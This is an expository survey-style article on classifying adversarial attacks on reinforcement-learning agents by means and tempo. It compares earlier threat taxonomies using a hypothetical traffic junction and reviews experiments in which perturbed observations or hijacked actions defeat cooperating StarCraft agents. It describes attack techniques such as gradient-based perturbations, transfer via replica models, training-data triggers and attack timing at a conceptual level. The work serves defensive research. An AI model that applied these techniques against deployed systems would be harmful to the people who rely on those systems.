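# Classifying adversarial attacks on learned agents by means and tempo

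## Learned agents and what it means to attack one

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions in sequence by a rule it acquired through training. Programs that play video games, steer robots or manage power networks can work this way. An adversarial attack on such an agent is interference meant to make it act badly. Researchers classify these attacks to compare them and to check which ones a given defence covers. Among other things, they record how an attack reaches the agent (its means) and when it does so (its timing). Describing these requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error.

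### The loop of observation, action and reward

A learned agent driving a car toward a junction, for example, acts in a loop, and each round of the loop is called a time step. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as its own position and the positions of any cars within sensor range. It then picks an action, which here is either stop or go. The environment (the road and everyone else on it) changes in response and returns a number called the reward, which measures how well things are going. One complete run of the task is an episode.

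The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a function with many weights that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the world at a given moment. The policy normally receives only the observation. This matters for security because an attacker who cannot move any of the cars may still be able to change the information the policy receives about them.

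The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99 in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

From this follows the Q-value, the agent's estimate of the future reward that an action will bring. If the agent acts as well as it can afterwards, and leaving chance aside, the Q-value of taking action a in state s obeys

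Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that results, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent trained by Q-learning has a network that estimates these values, and it takes the action with the highest one.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) describes attacks on a simulated junction whose reward subtracts 10 for each collision and 0.01 for each step a car spends in the system. At an empty crossing, stopping unnecessarily adds one step of delay, so the Q-values of stop and go differ by roughly 0.01. If another car is about to enter the same square, they differ by roughly 10, so the wrong action loses about a thousand times as much reward as it would at the empty crossing.

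### From adversarial examples to attacks on a sequence

Changing a neural network's input too slightly for a person to notice can still produce a very different output. An input altered on purpose to do this is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually craft one using the network's gradient, which measures how much the network's error changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error, and later methods repeat this in smaller steps. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) points out that an input crafted against one network often fools another with a different architecture, provided the two learned from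 similar data. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress on defences as slow even for "toy" problems such as robustness to small perturbations.

An agent's mistakes affect what it observes later, unlike those of a classifier, which handles each image separately. If a forged sensor reading makes a car roll one square too far, every later observation, even an accurate one, describes a situation that the car would otherwise have avoided and may not have been trained to handle. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an attack's effect may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate.

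Counting wrong actions is therefore a poor measure of harm. Standen and colleagues distinguish attack success, where the victim's action changes, from attack impact, where the system's performance falls as a result. If an attack makes a car stop one step early but the car still crosses safely, the attack has succeeded with almost no impact. In some of their experiments, the forced actions even improved performance, because they pushed the agents out of decent but suboptimal behaviour they had settled on.

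The attacker can also choose when to act. Lin and colleagues pointed out early on, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), that the adversary can decide at each step of an episode whether to attack. An episode of L steps therefore has 2 to the power L possible schedules, more than a million for twenty steps. Huang and colleagues, working at about the same time, attacked every step. Given the thousandfold difference at the junction, an attacker who waits for the crowded crossing could do most of the damage while altering only a fraction of the inputs, which would also give a defender less to notice.

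Many learned agents work in groups, where one agent's action can become part of another's observation, as when one car brakes in front of another. In an earlier survey, *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) suggested that an attack on a single agent might cascade through the whole system. They also guessed that a group running identical policies would be especially vulnerable, partly because its members differ so little. They found no study comparing such groups with mixed ones.

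### What the attacker knows, and where in the system's life it acts

An attacker with white-box knowledge knows the victim network's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only watch the victim or query it. Transfer reduces this disadvantage, since adversarial examples crafted against one model can also work against another. Behzadan and Munir describe a method introduced by Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker records how the target behaves, trains a replica on those records and some synthetic data, crafts adversarial examples against the replica with white-box methods, and then uses them on the original. Some black-box attacks may need very little data. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attack on cooperating agents that needed 1,000 samples where previous methods needed millions.

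Standen and colleagues add a category for attackers who use no information about the victim and might, for example, rotate a camera image or swap its colours. Their survey cites 25 papers under white-box knowledge, 21 under black-box and four under none, with six papers in both the white-box and black-box lists. The research therefore leans somewhat towards attackers who know everything about the victim. This is a sensible way to test the worst case, but it doesn't show how often real attackers would know that much.

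Attacks also differ in when the attacker acts, which is separate from what the attacker knows. During training, the attacker can tamper with the data or experience the policy learns from, which researchers call poisoning. In Behzadan and Munir's example, someone deliberately labels spam as harmless, and the spam filter gets worse once its owners retrain it on those labels. During deployment, the policy is normally fixed, and the attacker manipulates its inputs or outputs. Timing also affects what the learner can do about the attack. *Model and Method*, which proposes a training-time attack on cooperating agents, argues that results from deployment-time attacks may exaggerate the danger, since the learner had no chance to anticipate an attacker.

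Neither distinction is specific to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in general (NIST, 2025) includes both the life-cycle stage of an attack and the attacker's knowledge among its headings.

### The survey that introduced means and tempo

The classification by means and tempo comes from a 2023 survey by Maxwell Standen, Junae Kim and Claudia Szabo. Standen and Kim work at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and Szabo works at the University of Adelaide, where Standen also has a post. The survey is an "SoK" (systematisation of knowledge), a label security researchers give to papers that organise a scattered literature. *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

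Its three authors searched the literature systematically, running two search strings over ten leading conferences in machine learning, artificial intelligence and security, starting from 2010. The strings returned 160 and 88 papers, and following citations forward from three well-known papers turned up another 147. The pool came to 350 papers, presumably after the authors had removed duplicates. They kept only papers that contained an experiment, ran to at least five pages, and concerned an attack during execution on a deep reinforcement learning agent or a group of cooperating learned agents, or a defence against such an attack. That left 85 papers, and 57 after they had extracted the data they wanted.

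Standen and colleagues considered only attacks during execution, when agents are already trained and running, and left out poisoning. They distinguished five attack vectors, their term for the channels through which an attack reaches an agent. They also proposed two mathematical models that add an attacker to existing descriptions of multi-agent environments.

The survey defines an adversarial attack as "the intentional manipulation of aspects of an environment" that reduces the target's performance and makes it act irrationally or against its own interest. The word "intentional" fits one of the survey's own examples a little awkwardly. In that attack, from Blumenkamp and colleagues, an agent trained mainly to maximise its own reward harms the others as a side effect. A strict reading of the definition might exclude such an agent, but including it seems more useful, since the others are harmed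 whether or not the agent intends it.

In these papers, "tempo" means the choice of time steps at which the attacker interferes. In the 2023 models, a tempo function determines whether the attacker interferes in a given state. In the 2026 paper, it gives the probability that the attacker interferes at a given step. Attacking every step and attacking every fourth step are different tempos. Whether an attack happens during training or deployment is a separate distinction, which we can call stage. Stage and tempo are easy to confuse because both describe when an attack happens. Stage refers to a period in the life of the system, which may last years, while tempo refers to steps within an episode, which may last only seconds.

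### Four attackers at one junction

Suppose several cars use the junction, all driven by copies of one learned policy. At every step, they exchange messages about where they are and what they are about to do. Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) study the same kind of system in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, and describe joint training as performing better in typical traffic than training each vehicle alone. Suppose also that four attackers target the junction.

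Attacker A alters one car's sensor readings at every step, so that a nearby car vanishes from them or appears a few metres from where it really is. The attack changes only what the victim perceives. Behzadan and Munir warn that interference of this kind can force even an agent with a provably safe policy into a collision. A proof that the car will stop for whatever it detects gives little protection when the detection is false.

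Attacker B alters the radio messages that one car receives and leaves the sensors alone. B attacks at one step in four, an attack rate of 0.25. The other cars send accurate messages and get no indication that altered ones arrive. In the larger simulated junction of Standen and colleagues, where up to 20 cars shared their raw observations, a white-box attack of roughly this kind and rate raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 13.55. Unlike B, their attacker had the advantage of being able to switch victims from step to step.

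Attacker C has no access to anyone else's equipment and needs only permission to use the road. C drives its own car legally, but in ways that make the other cars fail. It might creep up to the edge of the crossing, stop, and creep again, until cars that never met such behaviour in training either freeze or pull out at the wrong moment. Every sensor reading and message in the system would still be accurate.

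Attacker D altered the training data before the cars were on the road, so that a later signal triggers a bad action. For example, a sticker on a road sign could make a car go when it should stop. Until the signal appears, the cars drive normally, so ordinary testing would probably find nothing wrong. D falls outside the survey's scope because the tampering took place in training. But the resulting crash happens at a particular time step of a particular episode, so an investigator could date the attack to either the tampering or the crash.

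## What earlier threat taxonomies classify by

Researchers had been classifying attacks on machine learning for seventeen years before Standen, Kim and Szabo released their survey. Much of the early work dealt with spam filters and intrusion detectors, which classify one input at a time. Later authors broadened the categories, and some reorganized them around the loop of observation, action and reward. Standen and colleagues claim that the schemes they reviewed cannot accommodate certain attacks on groups of agents. Evaluating that claim requires each scheme's exact definitions, and it helps to apply them to the four attackers at the junction.

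### Three axes from the study of spam filters

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks along three axes, extending a scheme that Barreno and others published in 2006. The paper assumes the target is a filter that separates harmful inputs from benign ones.

The influence axis separates attacks by whether they alter training. A causative attack changes what the system learns through control over its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the system already makes. The security violation axis separates attacks by the kind of error they cause. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter (a false negative), while an availability attack denies people the use of the system, usually by making the filter block benign inputs (false positives). Specificity ranges from attacks on one particular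 input (targeted) to attacks on a broad class of inputs (indiscriminate). The three axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack.

In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so if its owner retrains it on the harmless message, the advert may later get through. A spammer who only disguises an advert's wording, without influencing the training data, is making an exploratory integrity attack.

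Barreno and colleagues also describe an attack as a game between attacker and defender. Influence determines the order of play and which moves the attacker can make. Security violation and specificity determine which errors harm the defender most.

All of this needs some translation to apply to the junction, because a car does not filter anything and so has no false negatives or false positives in the original sense. The nearest equivalent is probably to count a wrong "go" that ends in a collision as an integrity violation, and a wrong "stop" that holds up traffic as an availability violation.

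A year later, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy to the list of security violations, which covers attackers who use a system's responses to learn confidential information. The paper also describes an attack in which timing is important. The attacker wants to flood a network without setting off a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. While the detector is training, the attacker adds junk traffic and increases the amount every week by a fixed factor, so that the detector gradually learns to treat it as normal. The paper tests weekly factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. Over twenty weeks, the smallest multiplies the junk by about 1.2 and the largest by about 16. With the two larger factors, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. The smaller factors took many weeks to do the same damage but were stealthier.

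All four schedules get the same label (causative, integrity, targeted), even though the experiment varied the schedule. The schedules are measured in weeks of training, a much coarser scale than the steps of an episode, so they don't differ in tempo in Standen and colleagues' sense. Still, the experiment shows that researchers were studying the pace of attacks by 2011, although they didn't make it an axis of classification.

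### Surface, goal, knowledge and capability

The schemes that followed describe a whole threat model, which is a profile of the attackers a system has to withstand. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) builds its threat model from an attack surface and the attacker's capabilities and goals.

The attack surface includes every stage of the system's data pipeline. Sensors or databases supply the inputs, software turns them into numbers, the model produces an output, and another system or a person acts on that output. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, or earlier, while the developers are collecting training data. For a car, the pipeline starts with a road sign in the physical world and ends with the brakes.

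Papernot and colleagues define capabilities as "the whats and hows of the available attacks", covering both what attackers know and what they can do. In deployment, they mainly distinguish white-box from black-box attackers. In training, they distinguish attackers who can only read the data, those who can insert or alter it, and those who can change the learning algorithm itself (logic corruption). They add that someone attacking a reinforcement learner can also alter the environment it learns in. They classify attackers' goals as violating confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. Their examples involving cars support the translation suggested above. Making a vehicle misread a sign and accelerate violates integrity, while making it stop on a highway and block the traffic behind it violates availability.

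Papernot and colleagues' table of deployment-time attacks also shows whether the attacker can change the model's input directly or only through the rest of the pipeline. Someone who wears specially printed glasses in front of a face-recognition camera, for example, can change the input only through the pipeline. This is a distinction about means, but the 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues does not use it as a heading and puts a hacked sensor and an altered scene in the same category, observation perturbation.

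Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and they are more exact about each. They write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows X and f, and has to collect substitute data and train a substitute model to estimate w. A black-box attacker has only rough versions of all four. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that such an attacker knows nothing, since anybody attacking an image classifier knows at least that it takes pixels. They would presumably say the same of Standen and colleagues' category for attacks that use no information about the victim. Someone who rotates a camera knows that the system relies on one.

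Capability consists of the attacker's influence over the data and the constraints on how the attacker can modify it. Influence is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if only test data. The attacker starts with a set of samples, D_c, and can alter them only within a set of permitted modifications, Φ(D_c). Disguised malware, for example, must still work as malware. Goal, knowledge and capability together define an optimisation problem whose solution is the best attack available to that attacker. The scheme can therefore be used to generate test attacks as well as to classify known ones.

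Biggio and Roli classify the attacker's goal by security violation and attack specificity, and add a new property, error specificity, which is whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. This distinction makes no difference at a junction where the only actions are stop and go, because each step has only one wrong answer, but it would matter for a car that could also steer.

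Earlier taxonomies use the word "targeted" in two senses. For Barreno and colleagues, and for Biggio and Roli, a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs. Standen and colleagues also use "targeted" for an attack that forces a particular action, which Biggio and Roli would call a specific error. Biggio and Roli warn about this double use in a footnote.

Their framework covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Papernot and colleagues also focus on classification, although they expect some of their observations to apply to reinforcement learning.

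### A standard vocabulary, and an old one still in use

NIST's taxonomy is meant to replace the competing schemes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify an attack by five things: the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The junction's cars fit better among predictive systems than among those that generate text and images.

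The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the test data, meaning the inputs a deployed model receives. An attacker may also have query access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The taxonomy also gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, in which an attacker changes a deployed model's inputs so that it gives wrong answers.

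Vassilev and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as one of several ways to train a model, but none of the six capabilities refers to an agent's actions, messages between agents or time steps. They also leave attacks on the platform that a model runs on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Attacker B has to break into a radio link before changing any message, so the break-in would probably count as ordinary network security, and only the effect on the driving policy as adversarial machine learning. Some of what looks like a gap in the older schemes may be a deliberate limit on their scope.

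Barreno's vocabulary is still in use almost two decades after the 2006 paper. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that scores the risk of different attacks on a particular system, using a questionnaire for the system's owner and a dataset of published attacks. In an appendix, it divides attacks by phase into causative and exploratory. Both terms have broadened slightly, so that causative attacks now include direct changes to the model, and exploratory attacks include inputs that waste computing time. The paper also divides attacks by objective, specificity, attacker knowledge and execution mode, which can be digital, physical or a hybrid. Execution mode is another partial record of means, since it separates altered data from an altered traffic sign but doesn't distinguish one digital channel from another.

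### Taxonomies built around the agent's loop

Authors who started from reinforcement learning mostly chose a different principle, classifying attacks by the part of the agent's loop that the attacker changes.

Behzadan and Munir name five attack surfaces: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory (the record of past steps from which the agent learns) and the actuator, which carries out the chosen action. They treat capability separately, as the actions and information available to the attacker. They also separate information about the agent from information about the environment, since an attacker might know every rule of a video game and nothing about the network playing it. Attacks can be active, or passive if the attacker only watches to learn about the policy.

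Two of their surfaces, the reward signal and the experience memory, matter mainly in training. The other three correspond closely to three of Standen and colleagues' five channels. An attack on the sensors is an observation perturbation, an attack on the actuator is an action perturbation, and an attacker who changes the environment can do much of what a hostile opponent does. The 2023 survey adds two channels for messages, one for altering existing messages and one for sending new ones.

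Behzadan and Munir also give the attacker a budget, which can limit how many pixels are altered at each step and how often frames are altered, to one in every B_f. Attacker B, who changes messages at one step in four, would fit a budget of B_f = 4. Something close to the attack rate was therefore in the literature by 2018, as a limit on the attacker.

Several other schemes follow the same principle but use different categories. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues separated attacks on observations, on actions and on the dynamics of the environment. According to Standen and colleagues, the survey by Ilahi and colleagues sorts attacks by state, action, reward and agent space, and covers both training and deployment. The exception is Bai and colleagues, who classify attacks by the information the attacker needs. Standen and colleagues adopted their white-box and black-box categories.

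Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, divide a time step more finely than anyone else here. They distinguish five elements that an attacker can perturb:

- the observation, before the agent sees it
- the action, after the agent has chosen it
- the current state, after the agent has chosen its action but before the environment responds
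- the transition function, which is the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next
- the next state, after the environment has responded but before the agent chooses again

They then group the five by their effect. Perturbing the observation alters what the agent perceives, while perturbing any of the other four alters the dynamics, or what the agent's actions lead to. This matters because a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. For example, adding a nonexistent car to the sensor readings achieves nothing if the agent's car would have stopped anyway. But a single change to the dynamics can affect everything that follows, because it moves the environment to a different state whatever the agent decides.

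The October 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts attacks into four groups: those on the state space, the action space, the reward function and the model. The groups overlap. The state-space group covers observations, the environment and training data, and it includes altering the reward function as a way to manipulate the environment, although reward has its own group. The survey lists MARNet, an attack by Chen and colleagues on cooperating agents, under manipulated observations. MARNet combines hidden triggers, tampered actions and manipulated rewards, so it could fit at least three of the four groups. Listing it under observations records where the trigger appears but not how the agents came to respond to it.

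### The four attackers under seven schemes

None of these authors discusses the junction, so the labels below come from applying their definitions to it. To keep the comparison fair, suppose that A, B and C know equally little about the driving policy. Suppose also that they are satisfied with any collision, while D wants one when the trigger appears.

| Scheme | A: alters one car's sensor readings at every step | B: alters messages to one car at one step in four | C: drives legally but disruptively | D: alters training data and uses a later trigger | Identical labels |
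|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Causative, integrity, targeted | A, B and C |
| Papernot and colleagues | Deployment, input collection, integrity | Deployment, input collection, integrity | Deployment, physical world, integrity | Training, altered data, integrity | A and B |
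| Vassilev and colleagues | Deployment, test data control, evasion | Deployment, test data control, evasion | Deployment, evasion (nearest fit) | Training and test data control, backdoor poisoning | A and B; C nearly |
| Shapira and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate, digital | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate, digital | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate, physical | Causative, integrity, selective, digital with a physical trigger | A and B |
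| Behzadan and Munir | Deployment, sensors | Deployment, sensors | Deployment, environment | Training, experience memory | A and B, unless the budget is recorded |
| Schott and colleagues | Observation function | Observation function | Transition function | Outside the scope | A and B |
| *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | State space (observations) | State space (observations) | State space (environment) | State space (observations, like MARNet) | All four; A, B and D within the subgroup |

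A and B share a label in every row, although one works through sensors and the other through radio. Only Behzadan and Munir's budget can distinguish them, by how often they attack. If B switched to attacking at every step, the budget would not distinguish them either.

Four schemes classify C differently from A, and the October 2025 survey does so at the level of subgroups. C fits awkwardly into NIST's taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as making an altered input that resembles an original, and C's driving has no original. C drives in an unusual way, and the sensors record it correctly.

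D's row entries differ from everyone else's wherever a taxonomy includes the stage of the attack. The October 2025 survey divides attacks on neural networks in general into training-phase and inference-phase attacks, but its main grouping for agents omits stage. It therefore gives the same label to an attacker who corrupted the cars' training months ago and one who is spoofing their sensors today.

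### Is there really a gap?

In their review of other surveys, Standen and colleagues write that the classifications by Ilahi and by Bai cannot accommodate attacks specific to groups of agents. They give two examples: attacks on communications between cooperating agents, and adversarial policies, where a trained opponent in a competitive game exploits the victim's weaknesses through its own moves. This criticism does not concern timing. In their abstract, they also claim a separate gap in modelling frameworks, which they address with means and tempo.

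The claim about messages is largely right for the agent-specific schemes, since neither Behzadan and Munir's five surfaces nor Schott and colleagues' five elements include a channel between agents. But B still fits into every scheme in the table, because an altered message is part of what the car receives. Behzadan and Munir describe their attack on observations as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker sits between the environment and the agent and changes what passes. Standen and colleagues suggest the same technique for altering messages and acknowledge that an environment may deliver messages as part of the observation.

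The older labels leave out information that a defender would want. Message verification, which checks who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit, would stop an attacker like B who alters it on the way, but not A's false sensor readings or C's odd driving. An engineer who knows only that the threat is "evasion, with control over test data" can't tell whether message verification is worth paying for.

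The claim is much weaker for opponents who obey the rules. Barreno's exploratory spammer sends an email, as anyone may, and the filter misclassifies it. In that respect the spammer resembles C more than A. The 2010 scheme therefore had room for rule-abiding attackers from the start, but it doesn't distinguish them from attackers who tamper with someone else's input. The distinction hardly matters for a spam filter, since the attacker writes the whole message, but it matters a lot at a junction, because any driver could produce C's behaviour by accident.

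By 2018, Behzadan and Munir had covered this distinction under their environment attack surface. Their example is an attacker who rearranges obstacles on a road to steer an autonomous car off its intended path. They also distinguish the security of agents from adversarial reinforcement learning, where agents compete to maximise their own rewards. They write that some security problems can take that form, but that an attacker need not be a learning agent.

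Ilahi's survey may not single out adversarial policies in its categories, but this part of the complaint still fits it poorly. By Standen and colleagues' own account, the survey has a category for the agent space and discusses the best-known adversarial policies, the trained opponents of Gleave and colleagues.

The older schemes mostly leave out timing. Barreno's axes, Papernot's pipeline and NIST's five headings give the same labels to A and to a variant of A who alters the same sensors only when another car is close. Biggio and Roli's constraint Φ could in principle limit changes to some of an episode's observations, but they wrote it for collections of separate samples, whose order doesn't matter.

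Behzadan and Munir's budget comes closest to specifying tempo, the rule that picks which steps to attack, but it only limits the attack rate. Suppose an episode has twenty steps and the budget allows one altered observation in each successive block of four. An attacker who uses the whole allowance still has 4 to the power 5, or 1,024, schedules to choose from. Some fall mostly on empty crossings, where a wrong action does almost no harm, and others on crowded ones, but the budget doesn't distinguish between them.

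Behzadan and Munir's table of the literature also doesn't separate attacks by timing. They describe Lin et al.'s selectively timed attacks at some length, but list the paper in the same cell as Huang et al.'s every-step attacks, under white-box attacks on observations at test time. The October 2025 survey reports one grouping that mentions timing, in which You et al. divide attacks into untargeted full-time, untargeted strategically timed, and targeted ones. Because this grouping puts timing and goal in a single list, it doesn't distinguish targeted attacks by their timing.

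Standen and colleagues' own 2023 classification also omits tempo. Its three headings are attack vector, information and objective. Their tables of attacks record details such as the information used, the objective, the algorithm attacked and the mathematical framework, but have no column for tempo. Tempo appears only in the two formal models they propose later in the survey. They also credit earlier surveys, Ilahi's in particular, with covering research on when to attack, though those surveys did not make timing a heading either.

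Most earlier taxonomies had a place for these attacks, but they seem to have seldom recorded the details that distinguish one agent attack from another. Every means and schedule falls under "capability" as Papernot and colleagues define it, because each is a "what" or a "how". But a category that broad can't sort attacks until someone lists its possible values. NIST lists six, and none of them separates A from B.

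### What means and tempo leave out

The older schemes also record things that a label made of means and tempo does not, most obviously in the case of Attacker D. Standen and colleagues deliberately excluded training-time attacks, but an owner deciding where to spend a security budget must consider them. NIST distinguishes an attacker who can add training examples from one who can also choose their labels, and both from one who can change the source code. Each calls for a different safeguard, but the five channels don't distinguish between them.

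Privacy is another omission. Suppose a fifth attacker parks by the junction, records how the cars behave and trains a copy of their policy. Behzadan and Munir would call this a passive attack on confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues would call it model extraction. Under the 2023 survey's definition, it isn't an adversarial attack, because the attacker manipulates nothing and the cars drive as well as before. But the attacker may be preparing a black-box attack. A record that starts with the first altered observation would miss this preparation, which might be the easiest part to interrupt.

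Standen and colleagues record an attack's objective, such as forcing a specific action, steering the agent to a chosen state or lowering its reward. These objectives don't distinguish between kinds of harm, such as a crash and a traffic jam, and the effect on reward can be identical. In their 2026 junction experiments, holding up twenty cars for fifty steps each lowers the reward exactly as much as one collision. The city that runs the junction would surely not regard the two as equal, and the older division between integrity and availability separates them.

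Shapira and colleagues take this further than the others. In their questionnaire, the owner rates the severity of eleven possible impacts: three on integrity, four on privacy and four on availability. These impacts include wrong outputs whenever a hidden trigger appears, exposure of the training data, and inputs that make the system slow or expensive to run. A slowdown could be serious for a car that has to choose between stop and go within a fraction of a second. Such an attack might leave every observation, message and chosen action correct and still cause a crash because the action came too late.

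## Means: the five ways an attack reaches an agent

The five attack vectors in the 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues separate Attackers A and B, whom all seven earlier schemes grouped together. An attack's vector depends on what the attacker must be able to do and which part of the agent's loop the attack changes first.

| Vector | What the attacker must be able to do | What changes first | At the junction |
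|---|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | Override or distort an action after the policy has chosen it | The action that the environment receives | Someone fits a device between the driving computer and the brakes |
| Observation perturbation | Alter the sensors, or the scene they record | What the victim perceives | Attacker A |
| Communication perturbation | Intercept and alter messages between cooperating agents | The content of an existing message | Attacker B |
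| Malicious communication | Send messages to the victim | The set of messages the victim receives | A stranger with a transmitter announces that the crossing is clear |
| Natural adversarial example | Take ordinary actions in the shared environment | The state of the environment | Attacker C |

Attacker D has no row because D acted during training, although the sticker that later triggers the bad action would count as an observation perturbation. The survey found five papers on action perturbation, six on natural adversarial examples and two on each kind of message attack, but its table of observation attacks, in an appendix, is much longer.

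### Taking over the victim's actions

Action perturbation is the most direct vector, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the policy. The policy observes the road correctly and selects stop, but the attacker makes the car go. Where actions are continuous, like the force a motor applies, a magnitude limit can confine the attacker to small changes. At the junction, the only actions are stop and go, so such a limit would be meaningless.

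Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harm an attacker can do by controlling one member of a team. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who studied timing in 2017.) In StarCraft II, a strategy game often used to test cooperating agents, five units fought a matching team controlled by the game. A method called QMIX had trained the five together, but during play each unit acted on its own partial observations. The attacker took over one of the five, and the researchers ran 500 games for each way of choosing that unit's actions.

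Without interference, the team won 99.8% of its games. It won 3.4% when the victim acted at random and 1.0% when the victim always took the action its own network rated lowest. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy that picked the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward. With that policy in control, the team lost every game. The victim usually walked away and hid until the rest of its team was almost beaten, then came back and got itself killed.

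The random actions alone cut the team's reward from 20 to 11.1, while the best adversarial policy cut it to 9.35. More than four fifths of the damage therefore came from one unit behaving senselessly, and choosing its actions cleverly added fairly little. The loss may reflect more than a team of five being one member short in an even fight, because later tests in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggest that a hostile teammate can do more harm than an absent one. In the ordinary game, ten marines with learned policies beat eleven computer-controlled marines almost every time. Under the paper's action attack, a team of eleven learned marines won only occasionally, and only with QMIX.

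Standen and colleagues doubt that win rates and rewards can reveal what an action attack exploits. They suggest measuring regret, which is how much worse the agent's action was than the best one available, judged in hindsight. Regret at the attacked step would measure how much harm a forced action can do, and regret over the following steps would measure how badly the agent recovers. Lin and colleagues' attacker controlled the victim throughout, so their experiment couldn't show whether the victim would have recovered.

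### Feeding the victim false observations

An attacker who can't change the victim's actions directly may get the same result by altering what the victim perceives. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017), an early demonstration, covered four Atari games and three training algorithms. All the policies were vulnerable to white-box attacks, though those trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant than those trained with DQN. Adversarial examples also transferred between policies that had learned the same game.

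Lin and colleagues applied the idea to their StarCraft team. Each unit observes 96 numbers between −1 and 1, which describe features such as its health and surroundings. At each time step, the adversarial policy selected the action that would hurt the team most, and the attacker then altered the victim's observation until the victim's network chose that action.

Altering the victim's observations was harder than altering images. Changing a single number, such as the victim's health, tended to raise or lower the Q-values of all its actions together, so their ranking stayed the same. The researchers therefore changed two numbers at once, choosing pairs that raised the Q-value of the wanted action and lowered the others overall. If small changes failed, they tried larger ones. They also discouraged the adversarial policy from choosing target actions with Q-values far below the victim's highest,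 since those were hard to induce.

The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. (The paper's figures for the undisturbed team vary slightly.) The team's reward fell by 10.62, compared with 10.65 when the attacker controlled the same unit's actions directly, so false observations were almost as damaging as direct control. A cruder attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, left the team with a 28.7% win rate and did less damage than making the unit act at random.

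The alterations added up to 8.33 on average across the 96 numbers, equivalent to moving about four of them from one extreme to the other. This is a small part of the observation, but a monitor that checked health readings against expected values might well detect the changes.

Later work broadly confirms the weakness. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* reports drops from 100% to below 15% for both QMIX and another method, MAPPO. MAPPO held up somewhat better. The networks that control the units during play have the same structure in both methods, so the paper suggests that the difference comes from training. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and report that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal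 simulations often lose their robustness under real-world uncertainty.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) describes StarCraft teams trained for robustness and tested with random noise in the reported positions of enemy units. As the researchers raised the robustness setting, the win rate under noise first improved and then declined. Robust training did not always worsen play in the original environment, and sometimes improved it. But random noise is a much milder test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging error, so the result doesn't show that these teams would survive Lin and colleagues' attack.

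### Patches, rotations and vanishing pedestrians

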